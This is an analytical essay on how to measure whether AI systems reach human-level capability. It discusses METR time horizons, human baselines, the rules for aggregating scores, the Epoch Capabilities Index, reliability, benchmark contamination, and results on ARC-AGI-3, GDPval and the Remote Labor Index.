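In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's November update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered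 none of the designs useful. However, the newest models' designs were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so progress on such tasks may be fast.

Measuring how long people take on a task introduces its own errors. If two experts finish a task in two hours and two others give up, it counts as a two-hour task even though half of them couldn't do it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate.

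This makes the trend more trustworthy than any single measurement. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and curve. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) said that the limited selection of tasks often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, and that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that, among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are barely harder for AI. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes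 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Equal conditions

Even with the right people, the conditions of the test can decide the result. Kang and colleagues gave 120 people questions about images, with two possible answers to each, and varied how long they saw the image and when they saw the question. These were the results for the 100 who took part online:

| Order and viewing time | Correct answers |
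|---|---|
| Image for 80 milliseconds, then question | 66.9% |
| Question first, then image for 80 milliseconds | 68.7% |
| Image for as long as they liked, then question | 75.8% |
| Question first, then image for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who glimpsed the image before seeing the question, but only six beat those who knew the question and had unlimited viewing time. For seven models, whether they beat people depended on how the people were tested, which most papers don't report. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and setting no time limit on viewing, which is closest to how AI models take such tests.

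Giving people and AI systems the same time limit isn't necessarily fair. The UK Biobank reasoning test gives people two minutes for 13 questions, which an AI could finish in seconds, so a comparison under that limit partly measures speed. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately, which would avoid this problem. In METR's original study, people failed if they hadn't finished after eight hours, while the AI systems had no time limit. The AI systems probably gained little from this, because they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

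The tools people are given can affect their scores as much as the time they have. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, Kang and colleagues' participants got at most 61 percent right, even with unlimited viewing time. The benchmark's creators had reported almost 99 percent for people. The two tests used different formats and sets of questions, but the gap may also be partly because participants couldn't zoom in and some details were too small to see on their screens. A model that received the full image had access to details that participants couldn't see, so a higher score would be little evidence that it understood the pictures better. Kang and colleagues suggest letting people zoom in or labelling their score as limited by the display.

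Practice is harder to equalise. An AI may have trained on thousands of similar questions, while the people in the comparison group are seeing the format for the first time. A few practice questions would help them learn the format but wouldn't replace years of experience. METR's professionals know their field but, like freelancers, are new to the project. METR therefore thinks the times it records are probably longer than people would need for equivalent work in their own jobs. An AI that matches a skilled newcomer on METR's tasks could still be well behind the employee who wrote the code.

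Human participants also need a reason to try. A crowd worker on a fixed fee earns more per hour by rushing, an incentive that an AI doesn't have. METR paid extra for speed or success. Kang and colleagues included attention checks, and in a follow-up study they excluded one participant for simply clicking through. Without such measures, people may score low only because they were bored.

The number of attempts can change the result even more. If an AI has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once in six attempts. Comparing that figure with a person's single attempt would be unfair. METR avoids this by counting all the runs. But repeated attempts are legitimate if an automatic check can pick out the correct answer, as it often can in programming. People should then be allowed to retry too, and the fairest limit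 may be to give the person and the AI the same budget. A day's wages, for example, could pay for a hundred attempts by the AI or one careful attempt by a person.

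## Combining scores and setting the pass mark

A test battery produces a list of scores, so deciding whether a system is human-level requires a rule for turning that list into a yes or no. Suppose a system scores 100 percent in eight domains and 0 percent in the other two. Its arithmetic mean, the sum of the scores divided by ten, is 80 percent. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 0 percent because two of the scores are zero. Its minimum score is also 0 percent. With a pass mark of 75 percent, the system passes as human-level if the rule uses the arithmetic mean, but fails with the lowest possible score if it uses the geometric mean or the minimum.

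| Scores in ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 100%, two at 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight at 100%, two at 1% | 80.2% | 39.8% | 1% |
| Eight at 100%, two at 50% | 90% | 87% | 50% |
| All ten at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The rules differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With the arithmetic mean, ten more points in mathematics are worth as much as ten more points in memory, however low the memory score is. The geometric mean rewards proportional gains, so going from 10 to 20 percent in one domain helps more than going from 50 to 90 percent in another. With the minimum, a system can improve in nine domains without raising its overall score.

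If no domain can score above 100 percent and the pass mark is also 100 percent, the choice of rule makes no difference, because all three rules give 100 only to a system with full marks in every domain. *A Definition of AGI* uses this pass mark, so a system with no memory can't pass, even though the paper uses an arithmetic mean. The choice matters when someone sets a lower pass mark or reads GPT-5's score of 57 as "more than halfway". With an arithmetic mean, a system could reach a pass mark of 90 while scoring zero in one of the ten domains.

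Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the partial scores because a system with 90 percent on speed and 0 percent on long-term memory storage still gets nine points for its speed. Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain new information is generally intelligent.

### The coherence-based score

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids picking one average by using a whole family of them, which mathematicians call generalised means:

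$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here n is the number of domains, $s_i$ is the score in domain i as a fraction of full marks, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores harder still. As p goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. The coherence score is the average of $M_p$ over the range from −1 to 1:

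$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp$$

For GPT-5, Fourati gets 58 percent at p = 1, 50 percent at p = 0.5, 16 percent at p = 0, and almost zero at p = −0.5 and p = −1. GPT-5's coherence score is 24 percent. GPT-4 scores 27 percent at p = 1 and has a coherence score of 7 percent.

GPT-5's 58 percent comes from an early version of *A Definition of AGI* and is one point too high. The summary table gave GPT-5 five points for working memory, but the scores for its parts (two for text, none for sound, one for images and one for combining them) add up to four. The corrected total is 57 percent, and the corrected profile has a coherence score of about 23 percent.

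The treatment of zeros is a bigger problem. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0 percent, not 16 percent. The mean also can't be calculated directly for negative values of p when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth of full marks and describes this as a kind of minimum detectable competence. But no test of a few dozen items can detect a millionth of an ability. Replacing the zero with 1 percent instead raises the coherence score for the same GPT-5 results to about 36 percent.

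The score is also very sensitive to improvements in the weakest domain. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, at 61 percent, but its coherence score is about 55 percent, more than double GPT-5's. Anyone tracking progress with this measure would see almost no change for years and then a large jump, only because one domain rose from near zero.

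How a designer divides the domains can also change the result. GPT-5 scored 0 percent on storing long-term memories and 40 percent on retrieving them. If the battery had a single domain for long-term memory, GPT-5 would score 20 percent there, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine domains would be 54 percent instead of 0. Dividing the domains further lowers the score. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within the reasoning domain, GPT-5 drops from 70 percent to 19, mostly because it scored 0 on inferring a hidden sorting rule, a task worth one of the domain's ten points.

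Fourati also argues that the coherence score agrees better with hard reasoning benchmarks, since versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because each model is compared with a different benchmark, and a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. Fourati is still right to penalise serious weaknesses. He recommends publishing both the arithmetic mean and the coherence score, because no single number can capture intelligence.

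For the working definition, the better rule depends on whether the work can be done without the missing ability. If people can't do their jobs without remembering last week, a system that can't remember it should fail, however good its mathematics is. A zero for drawing circles quickly with a mouse would hardly matter. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum score for each ability that production and research need, and ignore any marks above it.

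### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Average scores are comparable only if every system takes the same tests. Developers drop old benchmarks when they become too easy and adopt new ones, so two models released three years apart may have few tests in common. Schools have a similar problem when students sit different exams, and item response theory is the usual solution. It assumes that each person has an underlying ability and each question has a difficulty, and it estimates both from the right and wrong answers.

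The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model m on a benchmark b is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, about 13 points are enough.

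None of these quantities is known in advance, so the fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain the scores. If model A beats model B on one benchmark, and B beats C on another, the procedure can compare A with C even if they never took the same test. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability had risen roughly in a straight line over time.

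The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scaled all other scores accordingly. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that only differences between models' scores are meaningful and that the scale has no maximum. We therefore can't tell from a score of 160 whether a model is above or below human level.

A fixed pass mark on this scale would have two further problems. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift without anyone testing it again. The values are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could say whether the model had passed a mark of 155. Freezing the data and requiring the whole range to lie above the mark would solve both problems.

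### Adding people to the scale

The obvious way to get a human reference point is to have people take the same benchmarks and treat their results like another model's. They would need at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, as Epoch AI requires of any model it includes, because scores near the extremes are little help in placing a model on the scale.

A single scale also can't represent both people and models, because they find different benchmarks hard. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on tests like GPQA, while many models do the reverse. On a single scale, any person or model that scores above 50 percent on the harder benchmark should also score above 50 percent on the easier one. This is false of most people if ARC-AGI is the harder benchmark,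 and has been false of many models if GPQA is.

The lab's solution was to estimate four abilities instead of one and place nine groups of people on each, from average adults to committees of experts. These were the results at the end of August 2026:

| Ability | Where the best models stood |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Above average people, roughly level with skilled generalists, below experts |
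| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group |
| Long practical tasks on a computer | Roughly level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run them on the leading models |

Whether these models had reached human level therefore depends on which ability is tested and which group of people they are compared with. The science result also depends heavily on the benchmarks used. Skilled generalists got 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, less than they could expect from guessing, and specialists with doctorates got only 43 percent on a multiple-choice chemistry test on which the best model got 81. The lab thinks such tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science.

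These placements are shaky. Only 6 percent of possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, an average of about six per test-taker. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume in advance that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. Even then, four of its ten runs reached a different answer, which fit the data equally well but put the best models below average people on abstract puzzles. More human test results would improve the placements far more than better statistical methods would.

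This model also has the averaging problem. It predicts a benchmark score from a weighted sum of the four abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculations did not converge.

A human reference point could be a length of time instead of a score. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from how models perform, then links difficulty to how long the tasks take people, which avoids having to time people on every task. Like METR's time horizon, it gives a model's capability in minutes or hours of human work, but someone still has to decide how many hours count as human-level.

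Thresholds for AI can also serve purposes unrelated to human ability. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits, including that it doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Such a limit might be useful for safety,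 but it would fall wherever oversight stops being adequate, which could be well below or above human level.

### Median and 99th-percentile pass marks

Burnell and colleagues compare a system with people separately on each of DeepMind's ten faculties, so they don't need a common scale. They say a system above the human median in all ten would likely do well in many real-world situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. A system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle in some situations. A looser pass mark would require the system's average across the ten faculties to beat the median person's average.

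"Above the median in every faculty" sounds like a description of an ordinary person, but few people would meet it. If the ten abilities were independent of one another, a person would have a one in two chance of being above the median in each, so the share of people above it in all ten would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, which makes the pass mark less strict. Nobody has measured how closely these ten faculties are related, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that each ability follows a bell curve and that any two have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

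To build such a population, give each person eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve: one number for each ability, $Z_1$ to $Z_{10}$, and a shared handicap S. Let the person's level in ability i be

$$X_i = \frac{Z_i - S}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Because every ability contains the same S, any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. The median of each ability is zero, so a person is above the median in ability i when $Z_i$ is greater than S. The person is above the median in all ten abilities only if S is the lowest of the eleven numbers (S and the ten $Z_i$). Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

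| Pass mark | People who would pass if abilities were independent | People who would pass at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the overall average | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Median in every faculty | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 99th percentile in every faculty | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 100,000 |

In this illustration, ten people out of eleven would fail a test that sets the median as its standard. With 20 faculties instead of ten and the same correlation, only one person in 21 would pass. A designer could therefore make "human-level" almost twice as hard to reach just by dividing the faculties more finely.

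This makes the pass mark a poor definition of a typical person, though it doesn't make the pass mark wrong. Most people are below the median at something but manage well because they are seldom far below it. The worry with an AI is that one of its faculties could be below nearly the whole human range. Requiring at least the 10th percentile in every faculty would detect this, and about 60 percent of people would pass if the correlation were 0.5. Also requiring an overall average at or above the human median would come closer to what "as capable as a typical person" means. The 99th percentile in every faculty is a different standard altogether, which only about ten people in a city of a million would meet.

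Requiring a pass in every faculty also magnifies the effect of measurement error. Suppose a system's true level in each of the ten faculties is one standard error (the typical size of the random error in a test result) above the median. It has an 84 percent chance of passing each test but, if the errors are independent, only an 18 percent chance of passing all ten. At two standard errors above the median, the chance of passing all ten is still only 79 percent. Repeated attempts have the opposite effect, since a borderline system will eventually pass by luck. The organisers therefore need to fix the number of attempts beforehand and use enough questions to keep the errors small.

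### Reliability as part of the pass mark

A score of 97 percent could come from a system that always fails the same 3 percent of questions, or from one that can answer every question but slips at random 3 percent of the time. Repeating the test distinguishes the two. If a system has an independent 97 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each try, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in four tries but has only an 89 percent chance ($0.97^4$) of succeeding every time. Over 20 tries, the chance of succeeding every time falls to 54 percent. A system that always fails the same questions would answer the other 97 percent correctly however often the organisers repeated the test.

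*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built by Google researchers to measure this difference on easy questions. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four close variants, with tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture or naming the colour of certain letters in a neon sign. A question qualified only if it was simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading AI model to get wrong. At least one model on a panel of five also had to fail it at least once in four tries.

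They tested 18 models. The five best got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, and they succeeded on every group of questions when one success in several attempts was enough. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged only 85.8 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best of them as GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

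All five of the best models would therefore pass a 95 percent mark if it applied to single tries, but none would if it applied to consistent success. The results also suggest that these models' mistakes on easy questions come mostly from inconsistency, since each model could find the right answer some of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

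Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that some model had answered incorrectly, so the benchmark overstates how often mistakes occur in ordinary use. The 85.8 percent therefore doesn't mean that the best models are unreliable on one in seven everyday tasks. People also make mistakes on easy questions, especially when they have to answer hundreds of them. A reliability requirement for human-level AI should be based on the results of people who answered the same variants as many times, rather than on perfection.

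How much an error matters depends on whether anyone can catch it. If a system's errors are random and independent, taking a majority vote among its answers can raise accuracy from 97 percent with one try to 99.7 percent with three. If a system always makes the same mistake, voting doesn't help, but a firm can learn which tasks not to give it. That is harder when the errors have no apparent pattern. A battery that reported only single-try averages would give both systems the same score.

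The required reliability has an even larger effect on METR's time horizon, which uses a success rate of 50 percent. In the earlier worked example, with α = 3 and β = 0.5, a system had a horizon of 64 minutes. In the same equation, a success rate of 80 percent gives a horizon of about 9 minutes, and 99 percent gives one of under 7 seconds. The curve is much less trustworthy at 99 percent than near 50 percent, because checking it there would take hundreds of runs on very short tasks. But few employers would call a worker competent at hour-long tasks if the worker failed half of them, so a pass mark based on a time horizon should specify the success rate that skilled people achieve on the same tasks and require the AI to match it.

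## Whether passing the tests shows human-level capability

A system that passes every test has shown only that it gave good answers to those questions. Calling it human-level requires four assumptions: that it hadn't already seen the answers, that the questions measure the same ability in a machine as in a person, that the tested tasks are typical of the untested ones, and that success on tests carries over to real work. By late 2026 there was evidence on all four, and the assumption about real work was the most doubtful.

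### Contamination and training to the test

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, where researchers also publish many benchmarks. A model's training data may therefore include the questions later used to test it, a problem called contamination. A contaminated score is poor evidence of ability, because the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out.

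Contamination sometimes shows in what a model writes. ARC puzzles consist of coloured grids, which language models usually receive as digits, each standing for a colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of that year's results, reports that models used the right colours without being told the code. They had presumably learned it from ARC material in their training data. They knew the format better than a person who meets it for the first time, though they hadn't necessarily seen the answers to the hidden puzzles.

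One remedy is to use questions too new to be in the training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the model might have read about the older flaws, so the company also tested it on flaws from the previous three months.

Other designers keep their questions secret. ARC Prize has published 25 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games, along with 342 recordings of people playing. A system called Tycho, which adds game-modelling software to an existing AI model, scored 100 percent on the public games in July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Anyone can study those games for as long as they like, so that score is weak evidence of how Tycho would do on the hidden ones.

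Secrecy doesn't stop developers from training for a type of question, though. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high-school student to the SAT. For example, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03 percent, though on a different, private set of puzzles. The 76-million-parameter model is tiny compared with a leading language model and almost certainly can't do much else.

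Internet access can also leak answers during the test. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, lets models search the web. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found that about 5 percent of its tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, so a model can now look up what happened.

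Outsiders often can't tell how serious such problems are. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

Contamination can't explain every result, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Those proofs couldn't have been in the training data because they didn't exist yet. Individual benchmark scores may still be too high, but models clearly do more than recall answers.

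### Measuring the same ability in people and machines

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test can be valid for people but not for machines. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares using human tests on AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

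Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. They write questions meant to reflect some hidden trait, give them to a sample of the intended population, check which answers go together, and revise the questions until the pattern fits. A simple model of the result is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is a person's score on question i, ξ is the hidden trait, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the score depends on the trait. All these values come from a human sample. The test can compare people with machines only if it has measurement invariance, which means a person and a machine with the same level of the trait have the same probability of getting each score.

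Repeating back a list of digits shows how this can fail. How many digits a person can repeat depends heavily on working memory, so λ is large for people. A language model has the whole list in its input and can copy it, so its score hardly depends on how well it keeps track of things during a long job. Even if both scored 100 percent, an employer could learn much about working memory only from the person's score.

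Sühr and colleagues give a similar example from personality tests. Questionnaires include statements with opposite meanings and score half of them in reverse. A system that picks option 4 out of 5 every time gets 4 on half the items and 2 on the other half, for an average of 3. Human averages on one standard questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66, so a system that ignores the questions can still get a typical human score.

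Researchers can check for measurement invariance by estimating the loadings separately in a large sample of people and a large sample of models, then comparing the results. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with more than 4,500 models, so enough models are available. But many of them are closely related, so treating them as independent test-takers would overstate the evidence.

Some psychologists are willing to adapt human tests. Kevin McGrew, for example, helped build the ten-domain AI battery based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The objection is also much stronger against the claim that a model has an IQ of 130, which attributes a human trait to it, than against the claim that it can translate contracts, which doesn't. A good sample of translated contracts would establish the second claim whatever goes on inside the model, and the working definition needs mostly claims of that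 kind. Tests designed only for machines, which Sühr and colleagues want, couldn't by themselves show whether a machine matches people, because people would have to take them too.

A test that predicts a person's other abilities may not predict a machine's. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly read a client's email and notice that the client is upset, because these abilities usually come together in people. Without evidence that they also come together in machines, an AI's passing the exam supports few conclusions beyond its ability to answer exam questions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of AI that can solve research-level mathematics problems but asserts that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

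### What 100 percent means on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-3 avoids part of this problem because people and machines face the same unfamiliar games with the same information. Live Science reported a best AI score of 30.2 percent in July, evidently on this version, since models had already done much better on the older ones. Scores have risen very quickly since ARC Prize released the benchmark in late March. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The table shows the results that ARC Prize published in September and those that Faisal reports from December.

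| Model | Standard conditions | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not reported |

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of the games. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it tested 458 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco, and paid them about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game. The designers revised or discarded games that proved too hard, and kept a game only if at least two people solved it, usually out of about ten. The 100 percent figure therefore means that every game in the final set was solvable for somebody, not that people scored 100 percent on average.

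The results for the 25 public games give a better idea of how a typical person performs. People solved them in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried the hardest did. The AI scores aren't directly comparable with the 42 percent, because they also depend on how many levels a system completes and how efficiently. But Live Science's statement that people generally score close to 100 can't be right for this version.

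*ARC-AGI-2* had the same problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the benchmark's listed human score of 100 percent should have been about 53 percent. By contrast, the 98 percent listed for the original ARC-AGI was the score of a real person who attempted all 100 private puzzles.

A score of 100 percent means something different for AI systems, because ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number needed by the median person who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person, but this meant one lucky run could set the standard. With its developer's memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels. That is impressive because the median excludes people who did not complete the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games,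 and it acknowledges that they didn't.

People are still much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817. At most 110 of the 135 games can be hidden, so the run cost at least $171 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra would not count as human-level here under a definition that limits the machine's cost to a person's wages, at least at September's prices.

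One of the public games shows that failures can be misleading too. Eight of the 11 people who tried it solved it. In July, no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the game's first level, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI then let the same model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history, and it solved all six levels. The model could do the task, but the standard test conditions lacked features it needed. Whether this success counts in the model's favour depends on whether its users would normally have those features, and OpenAI's customers can turn them on.

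### Tests made from machine failures

ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of easy questions that Kelly and colleagues built at Google, likewise kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Choosing tasks this way is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how much AI can do overall.

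Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of task and a model fails at 100 of them. A benchmark made only from those 100 gives the model a score of zero, although it can do 99 percent of all the tasks. If the next model learns 90 of the 100, the score jumps to 90 percent, while the share of all tasks it can do rises from 99 to 99.9 percent. Both the very low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring and the very rapid rise since then may partly reflect this effect. The missing 1 percent could still be important if every job needed it.

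A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so highly that their results no longer show which is better. ARC-AGI-2 is nearly saturated, with four competition teams scoring above 85 percent in 2026. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Critics call replacing benchmarks like this "moving the goalposts", and Nguyen agrees that what counted as intelligence has shifted over the decades as machines succeeded at tasks that used to be hard.

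If failing a test makes it less likely that a system is human-level, then by the rules of probability, passing must make it more likely. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a system is human-level, and that 90 percent of human-level systems would pass a test but only 10 percent of other systems would. A pass should raise the estimate to 79 percent, and a failure should lower it to about 5 percent. Anyone who counted the failures of early 2026 as evidence against human-level AI should therefore count the later successes as some evidence for it.

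The weight a pass deserves can change, though. If developers learn to train for the test, so that 60 percent of systems that aren't human-level pass it, a pass raises the estimated probability that a system is human-level only to 39 percent. That would be a good reason to replace the test. Chess is the classic case, because programs that could do nothing else became better at it than any person, which showed that a machine doesn't need general ability to play chess well. The 76-million-parameter model is similar evidence about ARC-AGI-2. A machine's passing a test isn't by itself evidence that the test was bad.

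ARC Prize has mostly met this standard. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, rather than afterwards, that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to defend as a test of human-level AI because, according to Faisal, it will focus on creating new ideas instead of applying known ones. If most people can't do its tasks either, failing it will show only that a system isn't exceptionally inventive.

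### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Benchmarks of paid work avoid some of the guesswork about what test scores mean, because their tasks resemble work people are paid to do. Two prominent examples, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both compare an AI system's work with a professional's, but they give very different results.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
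| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts in 44 occupations | 240 real projects from freelancers |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets and emails | 3D models, animations, music and designs |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| An AI succeeds if | Experts prefer its work or call it a tie | Judges rate its work at least as good |
| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 2.5% |
| Highest score found | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) |

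To build GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked occupations in which people do much of the work on computers, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment from a price list. OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026), so the 74 percent probably understates what current models can do.

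The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance jobs that clients had paid for, at an average of $600 each. One job was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, which took the freelancer 60 hours. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent, but that figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects.

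Brand and Burnham attribute the gap between the two benchmarks to the length of the freelance projects and to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. Later data count against the first explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and perhaps slightly better. Models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon, which assumes that longer tasks are harder, therefore fits these projects badly.

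The type of work is therefore the likelier explanation. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, which is what language models are best at producing. A freelance designer, by contrast, has to operate specialised software and notice when the result looks wrong. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

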